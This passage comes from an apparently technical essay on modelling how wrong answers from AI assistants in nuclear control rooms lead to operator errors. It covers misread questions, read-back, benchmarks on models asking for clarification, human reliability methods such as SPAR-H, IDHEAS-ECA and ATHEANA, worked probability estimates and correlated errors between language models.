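The argument covers checks on whether the answer is true. Operators know what they meant to ask, so they can still catch a misreading if the answer shows how the assistant interpreted the question. "Close V-241" doesn't show this, but "To isolate the intact purification pipe, close V-241" would alert most operators to the misreading at once. Restating the question doesn't help if the restatement repeats the ambiguity, as in "To isolate the line, close V-241."

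The name of a piece of equipment in the answer helps an operator who knows the plant notice that the model misread the question, and an odd detail can help anyone. If the instructions begin with telling the chemistry staff the day before, the operator should realise that they are for a planned shutdown. But an operator in a hurry may take that line for standard text and skip to the next step.

The procedure's heading in the linked source usually names the pipe, which the answer does not. The step itself matches the answer, but the heading shows that the procedure is for a different pipe from the one the operator asked about. An operator who scans the page for "V-241" will find it and may stop there. Later clues are weaker, as with any answer that names a real but wrong valve.

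Some assistants state an assumption before they answer. Wen and colleagues found that in three of their four kinds of shortened question, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports whose agent showed no sign of noticing a gap. They suggest this is because agents notice only the more serious gaps. The result doesn't count against stating assumptions, since the test had no user who could object to them.

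### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a case that may belong to this kind. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department because he believed that a neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced the salt with sodium bromide bought online and eaten it for three months. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, and the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He had hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital before he recovered.

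The man had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, though the physicians thought this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. If he typed something like "What can replace chloride?", ChatGPT correctly answered a question about chemistry when he meant to ask about diet. This is conjecture because the physicians never saw the conversation. If he had mentioned food, the same answer would have been plainly false. He may also have received a warning and ignored it.

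The physicians asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what can replace chloride. The answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This shows that the misreading was possible with their wording and an old model, but not that the patient's question was misread. *Urology pearls when AI advice turns toxic* (2025), a physician's newspaper column in The Mining Journal, treats the case as a misunderstood question, but the columnist had no more evidence than the published report.

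### Solving the wrong problem

Decision theorists described a similar error fifty years ago. Statistics has two types of error, the false alarm and the miss. *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind* (Mitroff and Featheringham, 1974) added a third, defined as the probability of having solved the wrong problem. The term "error of the third kind" had already appeared in *Dialectical Decision Theory*, which proposed debate between opposing views to make the error less likely. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* applies the idea to management consultants, who tend to see the same troubled company as a case of whatever they specialise in.

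The idea explains why V-241 does not fit the two-by-two table of alarm research, which takes the question as given. The remedies transfer less well, because opposing views help people who have not yet worked out what their problem is. The operator in the leak knows the problem exactly and has only failed to convey it.

A closer match for the unstated plant condition is the mode error, an action that suits one state of a machine while the machine is in another, such as pressing the accelerator to go forwards with the car in reverse. Designers reduce these errors by displaying the mode clearly. An assistant that wrongly assumes the plant is in routine operation makes a similar error, and the operator can't see the assumption unless the answer states it.

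### Wrong-unit events

Nuclear plant staff have long made the mistake of taking the correct action on the wrong equipment. In April 1983, an operator at the Turkey Point plant in Florida closed the steam valves for the available emergency feedwater pumps instead of the valves on the other steam lines. Staff then verified the valve positions incorrectly for five days, and one operator had looked at the locks on the valves rather than their positions.

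Persinko and Ramey-Smith (1986), in *An Investigation of the Contributors to Wrong Unit or Wrong Train Events*, studied 35 such events for the NRC through interviews and visits to ten sites. Poor labels contributed to 19 events and poor procedures to 13. Some procedures covered both units, and staff followed the part for the wrong one. At the McGuire plant, a single procedure covered eight inverters in two units, and it also confused the second person checking the work. Six events involved what the investigators called "mind set", such as expecting the next job to resemble the last one. A topic carried over from earlier in a conversation has much the same effect on an assistant.

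Black (1987), in *Occurrence of Events Involving Wrong Unit / Wrong Train / Wrong Component*, added 28 events of this kind to a list of 220 from January 1981 to June 1986. These events can't supply a rate for misread questions, because nobody counted how many jobs staff did on the right unit, and many of the errors arose in maintenance and testing. Also, in most of the events the person went to the wrong place by mistake, whereas an operator following a wrong answer goes to the place it names.

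Persinko and Ramey-Smith found plants where valves in different units had the same number. At such a plant, the answer "V-214" is ambiguous even when it is correct. If the plant instead labels the valves 1-V-214 and 2-V-214, any answer that includes the number also shows the unit.

### Read-back

Control-room crews use read-back to catch misunderstood instructions. The person who receives an instruction repeats it, and the person who gave it confirms or corrects the repetition before anyone acts. Air traffic controllers and pilots do the same. Read-back lets the person who knows what the instruction meant compare that meaning with what the listener understood, which fact-checking does not do.

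An assistant could read back the operator's question before it answers: "You are isolating the leaking purification pipe in Unit 1, with the reactor at power." The operator needs a second or two to agree. The read-back has to name the equipment, the unit and the plant condition that the assistant has assumed, because repeating the operator's own words would catch a mishearing but not a misunderstanding of an ambiguous term.

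Restating the question can also mislead the operator. A model might restate the question correctly but answer from a passage about the intact pipe, and an operator who has just confirmed the restatement has less reason to check further. The operator still needs the line from the plant's records that shows which unit and equipment the passage covers. Operators who repeatedly see correct restatements will probably start to confirm them without reading.

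A read-back between people works better if it includes the purpose. A supervisor who hears "closing V-241" may only check that the valve exists, but one who hears "closing V-241 to stop the leak" can compare the action with the operator's intention.

### Whether models ask

An assistant that can't tell what the operator means could ask. Tests from 2025 and 2026 give very different figures for how often models ask, largely because the tests set up the choice differently.

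Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 general-knowledge questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly said yes for more than half of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, no model asked for clarification in more than about 5% of ambiguous cases. Adding retrieved passages made these requests even rarer, which matters for an assistant that retrieves documents for every answer. The gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than these results suggest, because many of the models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous.

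*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) required ten models to choose explicitly between asking for clarification and answering. Given an ambiguous opening question, the models chose to ask in 53% to 89% of cases. For questions with an unspecified location, the closest case to a missing unit, the range was 60% to 77%. Luo and colleagues also report that accuracy drops sharply at the user's second message. But their second-message figures match, to within a point, each model's first-message figure multiplied by its average score across types of user. The second-message figures probably count only conversations in which the model had also chosen correctly the first time, so they are weak evidence that models get worse as a conversation goes on.

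Newer agents rarely ask for clarification unprompted. In the test by Wen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of cases when the question lacked all its details, and in less than 2% when it lacked only its limits of time, place or subject. When only those limits were missing, GPT-5.4 showed no sign of detecting the gap in 57% to 93% of cases, depending on the test set. A question that omits a unit or plant condition resembles these cases.

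*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a Claude Opus model that was told to "finalize" something, which could mean saving it or sending it. The model saved it, which happened to be the safe choice, but never mentioned the other meaning. The verb "isolate" could cause the same trouble in a plant, where it can mean closing a valve or disconnecting the power.

Models can also ask too many questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the right choice in only 37% of Luo's conversations in which the simulated user had just supplied exact details, and usually asked again instead. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked needless questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any. An operator asked two needless questions during a leak may stop using the assistant or start typing "just tell me". A clarifying question can also be too vague to help. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of programming assistants, counts "Can you provide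 more details?" as a failure because the user can't tell which detail is missing.

A plant can influence whether a model asks for clarification. A model trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked on 85.6% of vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including clear ones. According to *AM-Bench* (2026), the rate at which agents ask varies about twice as much with the software around the model as with the model itself (standard deviations of 7.4 and 3.9 percentage points).

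That software could look up "the line" in the plant's equipment register, find two purification pipes, and show V-214 and V-241 side by side with the names of their pipes, so that the operator chooses instead of the model. The lookup would work for equipment and units that the register lists. It would not show that the operator wants to stop the pump during a leak rather than for routine maintenance, unless the assistant receives live plant data or the operator says so.

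## Which failure to model for each kind

After labelling a wrong answer, an analyst has to decide where it enters the plant's risk model. The analyst can add a human failure event called "operator follows wrong advice", or keep events such as "crew does not isolate the leaking pipe" and treat the advice as one of their causes. The choice affects which accidents the analyst finds and whether the model counts some of them twice.

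### New events or new causes

Michael Hildebrandt, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, proposes new events. Nuclear AI Wiki's *Human Reliability Analysis*, a page based on reports that Hildebrandt wrote in 2026, lists three:

- Follow incorrect AI: the operator acts on a wrong recommendation.
- Override correct AI: the operator rejects a correct recommendation.
- Fail to detect hallucination: the operator accepts invented information as fact.

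Hildebrandt argues that each needs its own method of estimation, because different performance influencing factors affect it.

Nuclear risk analysts conventionally define a human failure event by its effect on the plant. The NRC's 2005 guide, *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, advises analysts to place each event in the model next to the component, system or function that it makes unavailable. Readers of the model can then see what the failure does.

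A single basic event for "operator follows wrong advice" can't represent every case, because the equipment it disables depends on the error in the advice. In the leak, the crew should stop the purification pump and then close V-214 at 140 bar. An operator who closes V-224 instead cuts off cooling water to a pump in another system. One who closes V-214 with the purification pump running wrecks that pump, and one who acts at 139 bar does no harm.

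The three proposed events also overlap. An operator who closes V-224 because the assistant invented the number has both followed incorrect advice and failed to detect a hallucination. The events leave gaps too. The answer "Close V-214 at 140 bar" contains nothing false, so an operator who follows it and wrecks the pump doesn't clearly fit any of the three. The same is true of an operator who follows a correct answer to a misread question.

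In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri applied the convention to Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in March 2019 after a faulty sensor caused the flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly. They began with the function to preserve, stable flight and a safe landing, and then took five tasks from the checklist for a runaway stabilizer, such as disengaging the autopilot and trimming the aircraft by hand. They defined the human failure events as failures in these tasks and treated the software's behavior as part of the situation the crew faced.

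The same study shows that the convention can hide how an accident began. Jafarli and Al-Douri found 13 instances of crew failure behind these events and put only one in the information-gathering phase, although false information had started the accident. They conclude that analysts still need to define failure modes for AI systems and add them to the assessment.

Hildebrandt's proposal has three advantages. First, it would prompt analysts to look for accidents that no procedure suggests, such as the loss of cooling through V-224. The NRC recommends modelling errors of commission that could matter, and observes that the conditions leading to them may be rare but make the wrong action very likely. Second, analysts rank basic events by their contribution to risk. If wrong advice is included only in the probabilities of many other events, the ranking doesn't show how much risk the assistant adds.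 Third, one wrong answer can cause two failures, which analysts may treat as independent if the model doesn't show their common cause.

An analyst can keep these advantages without the new human failure events by adding a separate event for the assistant's wrong answer, which, like a broken gauge, is not a human failure. The human failure event still describes the lost function, and its probability depends on whether the answer was wrong. According to the NRC's guide, it is best to model random circumstances explicitly when they strongly affect operators, but this often makes a model too large. In that case, the analyst can average the probabilities with and without the circumstance, weighted by how often it occurs.

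Hildebrandt suggests something similar. According to Nuclear AI Wiki's *Report 5*, event trees should have one branch for whether the recommendation is correct and another for whether the operator follows it. These branches avoid most of the problems with the three events, because each path through the tree ends in a particular plant state. The list of three events is still a useful prompt when analysts search for accidents.

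If an existing event's probability already accounts for all kinds of bad information, adding a path for wrong advice counts some failures twice. The analyst should find out what the existing estimate includes before adding the path.

### How large an event should be

Analysts also disagree about how finely to divide a crew's work. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had the language model Claude Opus 4.1 write a human reliability analysis of a ruptured steam generator tube, a leak from the reactor's main circuit into the steam side of the plant. The model divided the crew's response into six human failure events, which two experts in the method found too fine a division. They noted that analysts commonly treat cooling the main circuit and lowering its pressure as one event, since each affects the other, and that this event already includes the model's last two events.

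The NRC's guide recommends separate events when parts of a task have different effects, depend on very different factors, or are linked to other actions in the model. By that test, the leak needs two events, one for isolating the pipe too late and one for losing the pump.

### The failure that each kind can cause

The table applies the five kinds of wrong advice to the leak. The steps (detecting, understanding, deciding and acting) come from the NRC's 2021 method. The last column lists the recovery points where someone could still notice the error, even if that is unlikely.

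| Kind and example | Operator's error | Step that fails | Cognitive failure mode | Recovery points left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: "close V-219", which doesn't exist | Omission: the pipe stays open while the operator looks for the valve | Deciding | Choosing an impossible action | Source, attempt, review |
| Fabrication: "close V-224", a real valve elsewhere | Commission: closes V-224 | Deciding | Choosing a wrong action | Source, plant response, review |
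| Omitted content: no instruction to stop the pump | Commission: closes V-214 with the pump running | Deciding | Acting on an incomplete plan | Source, review; attempt if there is an interlock |
| Omitted content: the leaking pipe is missing from a list of causes | Omission: doesn't isolate the pipe | Understanding | Wrong diagnosis | Plant response, review |
| Outdated procedure: 125 bar | Omission: acts late | Detecting | Waiting for the wrong signal | Source, if the operator checks the edition; review |
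| Misapplied procedure: "the pump may keep running", from a sister plant | Commission: closes V-214 with the pump running | Deciding | Choosing a wrong action | Source, if the operator checks which plant it covers; review; attempt if there is an interlock |
| Slightly wrong number: 120 bar | Omission: acts too late | Detecting | Waiting for the wrong signal | Source, review |
| Misread question: "close V-241", on the intact pipe | Commission: closes V-241, and the leak continues | Deciding | Choosing the right action for the wrong pipe | Reading, if the answer names the pipe; source; plant response; review |

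No row lists acting as the step that fails, because in every case the operator carries out the intended action. The NRC's guide tells analysts to assess both the diagnosis and the execution of a response, and to omit one only if they can justify it. For wrong advice, an analyst who looked up only the chance of operating a switch incorrectly would miss the main contribution to the error probability.

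### Entries that analysts could dispute

The wrong pressure limits are hard to classify. The table lists them under detection because the crew misses the cue that the task requires. However, the factors that usually affect detection, such as a poorly lit display or a distracted operator, do not cause this error. A clearer gauge would not prevent it, because the operator would still be waiting for the wrong figure.

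Alternatively, the analyst could treat a wrong limit as a loss of time. This suits a limit better because the analyst can calculate the delay from how fast the pressure falls. The analyst should then include the delay only in the time calculation, since also counting it as a missed cue would count the same error twice.

The nonexistent valve, V-219, also mainly delays the operator. The table lists this as an error of omission because the operator changes nothing in the plant while the leak continues. If the operator gives up on V-219 and closes the valve with the nearest number, the error becomes one of commission, and the remaining recovery points are those for V-224.

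When an answer leaves out the step of stopping the pump, some analysts would call the operator's error an omission. The NRC's definitions allow either label. The table uses commission because closing the valve causes the damage. If the operator had done nothing, the pump would have survived, although the leak would have continued. The label matters less here than for V-224, because an analyst will find "stop the pump" in the procedure whichever label applies.

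In these methods, understanding means the operator's grasp of what is happening in the plant. This operator knows that the purification pipe is leaking, so the assistant's misreading of the question is not a failure of understanding. If the analyst entered it as a wrong diagnosis, the model would wrongly include a confused crew, and the recommended remedy would probably be better training in diagnosing leaks.

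The last column can also make an error look easier to correct than it is. Under the NRC's guide, recovery actions need clear, timely cues, enough time and people to respond, and normally a procedure and training. An analyst could apply these conditions to the recovery points here, so that checking the source would count only if crews train to do it and can open the source quickly. According to the guide, people also find it hard to abandon their first interpretation. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stayed open for a long time despite new evidence and the arrival of different staff.

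### SPAR-H

SPAR-H starts with a basic error probability and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as time pressure. According to Hildebrandt's report, analysts could add multipliers for the assistant's reliability and for how well the operator's trust matches that reliability. The method's treatment of dependence would need a structural change, because the operator's response depends on both the crew's previous action and the assistant's recommendation.

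A multiplier can show that a situation is worse, but not which wrong action the operator takes or what could still reveal the error. An error involving V-224 and an omitted pump step might receive the same multiplier even though they disable different pumps.

Multiplying also assumes that wrong advice makes ordinary errors more frequent. If an operator would almost never choose the wrong valve unaided, the basic error probability is very low, and even a large multiplier may leave it low. But if the assistant wrongly names V-224 and the operator believes it, the ease of the task does little to prevent the error. It is better to model wrong advice as a separate path to failure and add its probability to that of ordinary error.

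### IDHEAS-ECA

The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA divides a task by the mental functions it requires. The method comes from *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022, NUREG-2256). Nuclear AI Wiki's *IDHEAS-ECA* gives the report number as 2199, which belongs to an earlier NRC method with a similar name, published in 2017. An analyst who looks up that number will find a real report on a different method.

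IDHEAS-ECA has five cognitive failure modes, one for each of the four steps in the table and one for coordination between teams, so it can distinguish an operator who waits for the wrong pressure from one who chooses the wrong valve. Analysts must also describe in writing how the event unfolds, set out a timeline and divide the work into tasks before they choose failure modes. This gives them a place to record what the operator asked, what the answer contained and when it arrived.

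The general method on which IDHEAS-ECA builds has a factor called "information availability and reliability", which in principle separates missing information from wrong information. Omitted content fits availability, and invented, outdated or slightly wrong content fits reliability. A correct answer to a misread question fits neither well, because the information is available and true. The factor also doesn't show whether the source would expose the error, which is the main difference between 120 bar and an outdated 125.

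Hildebrandt considers IDHEAS-ECA the easiest of the methods to extend because it separates how a step fails from the conditions that make failure likely. The proposed extension blurs this distinction by listing automation bias as a failure mode of decision-making. Automation bias helps explain why an operator closes V-224, but the failure is choosing V-224. An operator with no time to check could make the same choice without the bias.

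Hildebrandt also sees the assistant as a member of the team and considers the method's "teamwork" function the natural place for it, but the method has no function by that name. When Claude's analysis used the word in the 2025 study, the reviewing experts, who included Xing, corrected it to "interteam coordination" and added that the response to a ruptured tube typically doesn't need it. That function covers work between separate teams, such as a control room and an emergency centre. One operator typing a question at a desk doesn't create a second team, so an analyst should normally put the effect of the answer under detection, understanding or decision-making.

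The experts also commented that factors in IDHEAS-ECA begin at "no impact" and can only become negative, so analysts can't add a favourable factor for a good assistant. The assistant could lower the estimated error probability only by removing something that counts against the crew, such as missing information. The experts added that analysts typically give credit only for cues that the procedures name. Unless a plant writes the assistant into its procedures, a risk model could include the harm from wrong answers and leave out much of the benefit from right ones. A plant comparing operation with and without an assistant would have to allow for that imbalance.

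### ATHEANA

Analysts use ATHEANA to find error-forcing contexts, which are combinations of plant conditions and other circumstances that make a wrong action look right to a competent crew. The clearest example in the NRC's guide is Three Mile Island, where operators shut off the water being pumped into the reactor because they believed the system was full.

Advice to close V-224 or V-241 can create such a context, because the operator is trying to stop the leak and has a fluent answer that names a real valve. Of the three methods he examined, Hildebrandt rates ATHEANA the best for finding such scenarios. An analyst can search for them by going through the five kinds of wrong advice and asking, for example, what the crew would do if the answer named the neighbouring pipe's valve or gave a limit from the previous edition.

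When a plant changes its equipment or procedures, the NRC suggests that analysts conduct this search by looking for harmful actions that operators might take based on a single input, with no independent way to verify the state of the plant. Analysts also check whether several displays depend on the same faulty source. By this test, an assistant's answer and the passage it links to count as one input.

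ATHEANA offers less guidance on the many wrong answers that cause only delay. Examining each in detail isn't worth the effort, so analysts should use the method only for answers that could lead to harmful actions. Developers and users of ATHEANA found they could reduce the effort considerably by starting with the plant's critical functions and looking for weaknesses there.

Nuclear AI Wiki's *NUREG-1792 — Good Practices for HRA* states that the NRC's 2005 guide assigns ATHEANA to errors of commission, SPAR-H to screening and IDHEAS-ECA to cognitive analysis. The guide endorses no particular method and predates IDHEAS-ECA by more than a decade. Matching the methods to these uses is sensible, but analysts shouldn't cite the NRC for it.

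### Cause-based decision trees

The Electric Power Research Institute developed a method in which analysts follow a separate decision tree for each possible cause of a failed diagnosis, such as missing, misread or misleading information.

The trees' names resemble the five kinds of wrong advice, but they don't all match. Omitted content belongs under missing information, although the trees concern information that operators need from the plant, and in the leak example every gauge works. Fabrications, outdated procedures and slightly wrong numbers belong under misleading information. That is also the closest match for a misread question, because the assistant misreads the operator, who then reads the answer correctly. The tree for misread information covers an operator who misreads a display.

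The instruments and the current procedure are both correct, so an analyst who uses only them to answer the trees' questions about the leak could get a very low probability of failure. EPRI (2026) addresses a similar gap in its method. When several actions depend on one diagnosis and the trees give negligible results, it advises adding a new failure mode for setting the wrong priorities. An analyst could likewise add a tree for advice, with branches for whether the answer could lead to a harmful action, whether its source would expose the error, and whether someone else checks it separately.

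### A single factor for AI reliability

The simplest way to extend any of these methods is to add one factor for the assistant's reliability. Hildebrandt lists this factor alongside the correctness of the recommendation, the operator's trust, and the quality of communication. Reliability describes the assistant over many answers, while correctness concerns the current answer. Once an analyst assumes that the current answer is wrong, reliability matters mainly through the operator's trust, because people check a usually reliable assistant less.

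Suppose two assistants each give 20 wrong answers to 1,000 questions about leaks. One names valves that don't exist, and the other gives wrong limits between 115 and 122 bar. Both would get the same reliability factor. Operators sent to a nonexistent valve lose some time and then look elsewhere, but a crew that is given a wrong limit and needs four minutes for the work may miss its deadline without noticing anything wrong.

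The single factor also doesn't show what to improve. Checking an equipment register can catch V-219, document control can remove the outdated limit, and restating the question can expose the confusion between the two pipes. An analyst with just a reliability score can only recommend a better assistant, which might reduce the errors operators already catch but leave the others.

In Hildebrandt's sensitivity analysis, the factors for AI reliability and automation bias account for most of the uncertainty in the result. The analysis uses illustrative numbers because no nuclear data on assistants existed as of April 2026, so this finding partly reflects the ranges Hildebrandt chose. It still suggests that analysts would gain most by dividing these two factors into parts they can measure.

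A single factor is enough for screening, in which analysts assign high probabilities to find which events need closer study. The analyst can assume that every wrong answer leads to the failure and that nobody recovers. If the plant's risk is still acceptable under these assumptions, the kind of wrong answer doesn't affect the decision. The NRC's guide recommends a screening probability of at least 0.1 for a single failure after an accident has begun, and generally at least 0.05 for several failures together. The minimum for several failures matters here because the same assistant may mislead the crew twice.

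Screening covers only events that are already in the model. However high the analyst sets the probability of failing to isolate the leak, the result will not include the loss of the pump that V-224 supplies unless someone has thought of that event. The guide adds that high values left in place can direct attention to the wrong actions and hide weaknesses in how a plant works. It also advises analysts to revisit earlier screening when they assess a change to the plant, and installing an assistant is such a change.

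## Estimating how often each kind leads to failure

Once the risk model contains the right human failure events, the analyst needs a probability for each. An assistant adds new routes to the same failure, and an event tree, a diagram that branches at each uncertain step, keeps them apart. Hildebrandt's tree for assistants appears in *PSA Integration*, a page of Nuclear AI Wiki. (PSA, probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for the plant risk model.)

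### Hildebrandt's four branches

The tree branches wherever an operator decides something with the assistant's advice, and it has four paths:

| Advice | Operator | Outcome in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Follows it | Success |
| Correct | Overrides it | Possible error, from too little trust |
| Wrong | Follows it | Possible error, from automation bias |
| Wrong | Overrides it | Success, through independent judgement |

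The analyst estimates the harm from wrong advice by multiplying the chance that the advice is wrong by the chance that the operator follows it. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and operators follow 40% of its wrong answers, the probability that an operator receives and follows wrong advice is 2%.

The tree puts all wrong advice on one branch, although an operator who tries to follow "Close V-219" will find no such valve, while nothing stops one who waits for 120 bar instead of 140. "Follows" and "overrides" also fit incomplete answers badly. If the answer is "Close V-214 at 140 bar" and leaves out stopping the purification pump, an operator who stops the pump first out of habit and then does what the answer says has followed it and still avoided the failure.

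The other fault is that overriding wrong advice always counts as success. An operator who rejects V-224 may not know which valve is right, and may close V-241 next. Even one who finds V-214 in the procedure may have spent three of the ten minutes on the assistant.

### A separate term for each kind

The analyst can replace the wrong-and-followed path with a sum over the five kinds:

F = Σ qᵢ · aᵢ · uᵢ

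For each kind i, q is the chance that the answer contains an error of that kind, a is the chance that the operator adopts it, and u is the chance that nobody recovers it in time once adopted.

Each factor needs a narrow definition. Only errors that would cause the human failure event in question count towards q. A limit of 139 bar is wrong but harmless, so it doesn't count. A missing pump step counts towards the loss of the pump but not towards isolating the pipe too late. The rate must also be estimated from questions about leaks rather than routine questions.

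The calculation should count each recovery point once. Reading the answer and checking the source happen before the operator adopts the answer, so they lower a. The plant's response comes after adoption and lowers u. A supervisor's review lowers a if the supervisor speaks before the operator adopts the answer, and u otherwise.

The sum leaves out two ways to fail. The crew can fail after correct advice, by rejecting it, making a slip or running out of time. It can also fail after it has set wrong advice aside. The full estimate is

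P = Σ qᵢaᵢuᵢ + Σ qᵢ(1 − aᵢ)s + (1 − Q)c

where Q is the total of the q values, s is the chance of failure after the operator sets wrong advice aside, and c is the chance of failure after correct advice. Since s already includes the minutes lost to the wrong answer, the analyst shouldn't also raise the estimate for time pressure on the same grounds. The formula assumes that each wrong answer contains one harmful error. If some contain two, adding the kinds overstates the risk slightly.

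### Two assistants that are wrong equally often

Suppose, using a made-up figure, that two assistants each give a harmful wrong answer to 5% of questions about the leak. Assistant A mostly invents things, and assistant B mostly leaves things out.

| Kind | a | u | a × u | q for A | A's term | q for B | B's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 3% | 0.0006 | 0.5% | 0.0001 |
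| Omitted content | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.5% | 0.0015 | 3% | 0.0090 |
| Outdated or misapplied procedure | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5% | 0.0010 | 0.5% | 0.0010 |
| Slightly wrong number | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.5% | 0.0009 | 0.5% | 0.0009 |
| Misread question | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.5% | 0.0006 | 0.5% | 0.0006 |
| Total | | | | 5% | 0.0046 | 5% | 0.0116 |

B's wrong answers cause the failure two and a half times as often as A's. An analyst with a single branch for wrong advice might use the plain average of the five products, 0.164, and get 0.0082 for both assistants, which is too high for A and too low for B.

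The other two terms can decide whether an assistant is worth having. Suppose a crew fails 2% of the time after setting wrong advice aside (s = 0.02), 0.2% of the time after correct advice (c = 0.002), and 1% of the time without an assistant. The full estimate is then about 0.0072 for A and 0.0139 for B. Installing A would make the crew more likely to isolate the leak, and installing B would make it less likely, even though both assistants are right 95% of the time.

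A's sum depends a good deal on the low product for fabrication, which assumes that most invented instructions name equipment that doesn't exist. If 40% of them named real valves, and the product for those were 0.20, the average for fabrication would rise to 0.092 and A's sum to about 0.0068. A would still do better than B, but by a smaller margin.

An analyst also can't lower q without reconsidering the other terms. *PSA Integration* observes that a more reliable assistant gives wrong advice less often, but that operators who rely on it heavily are more likely to follow the wrong advice it does give. If a new version of B made half as many errors of each kind, but each product a × u rose by a third because operators checked less, the sum would fall by a third instead of a half.

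### Dependence formulas

The value of u usually covers several checks, and multiplying their failure rates is correct only if the checks are independent. The THERP handbook gives five formulas for the chance that a second action fails after the first has failed. In each, k is the chance that the second action would fail if it were independent of the first. The table applies the formulas to a second check with k = 1%, after a first check that misses the error 20% of the time.

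| Dependence | Formula | Second check fails after the first has failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 0.2% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 6% | 1.2% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 15% | 3% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 50.5% | 10% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

All five are cases of one formula, d + (1 − d)k, in which d is the degree of dependence: 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The formula assumes that the second check repeats the first failure on a share d of occasions and is independent on the rest. When k is much smaller than d, the result is close to d, so a more careful checker hardly helps. At high dependence (d = 1/2), cutting k from 1% to 0.1% lowers the chance of a second failure only from 50.5% to about 50%. Giving the checker a separate source of information helps far more because it lowers d.

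The three middle values of d have no documented basis. According to Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, the handbook itself recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park tried to estimate d from the errors of student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. Rearranging the formula gives

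d = (p − k) / (1 − k)

where p is the observed share of occasions on which the second action failed after the first had failed. They took k = 0.001 from SPAR-H, and their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%.

These estimates are preliminary and probably too high for a typical pair. Each rests on 12 to 16 trials with only one or two joint failures, and the eight pairs don't include any with no joint failures, which would have had an estimate of zero. The estimate of 100% for one pair comes from a single student who failed both actions. Yang and Park also found that dependence estimates were about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions took place in different areas of the control interface, which gives some support for having a supervisor check advice on a different screen.

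THERP's formulas describe small steps such as pressing buttons. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) conclude in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* that a mistaken picture of the situation links whole human failure events when it persists from one to the next. Information from any source can break the link if it corrects the picture. They list conditions that tend to preserve the mistaken picture, including missing or misleading feedback and masked symptoms. Wrong advice can produce such conditions. One example is the steady pressure after a crew adds water, and the crew's next decision is then likely to be wrong for the same reason.

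SPAR-H also has a rule for people who check one another, under which dependence must be at least moderate for the third error in a sequence and at least high for the fourth. Whaley and colleagues limit the rule to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder and have some psychological reason to agree, for example because the two know and trust each other and the check uses no form. A supervisor who glances at the answer on the operator's screen fits that description. If the analyst counts the wrong answer as the first error, the operator's acceptance of it as the second and the supervisor's as the third, the supervisor's check has at least moderate dependence and misses the error about 15% of the time instead of 1%. The analyst must judge whether a machine's answer counts as an error in the sequence, because the rule was written for people.

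If five independent checks each fail 10% of the time, they let through one error in 100,000. Whaley and colleagues suggest this as the lowest believable probability for a single human failure event. They argue that below this, rare causes that nobody has modelled begin to matter. For example, they note that a man in his forties has about a one in a million chance per hour of dying of a heart attack.

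Dependence between actions can also reduce the risk of failure. A summary by the Risk Institute (2026) at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes a method by Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh that updates the probability of each later action from evidence about the earlier ones. In their valve-operation example, dependence did not always increase the risk. Similarly, an operator who tries and fails to find V-219 could become more suspicious of the assistant's next answer.

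### Checking with the same model or the same document

Asking a second language model to check the advice is less useful the more often the two models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time in the larger group of models and 60% in the smaller. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 13% and 33%.

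Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, gave the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer had no publicly known connection but gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A plant that uses two of the best available models to check each other may therefore get less independence than it would from two weaker ones, though the better models also make fewer errors.

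Kim and colleagues used single models to judge other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. A second model checking a control-room assistant would likewise let through the errors they share.

Some of the agreement between models may come from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered wrongly. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong option. All 37 chose the same option on one question, and 36 did on six others. In some cases the models agreed because the question or its official answer was wrong, so figures like those from Kim and colleagues probably overstate shared error somewhat.

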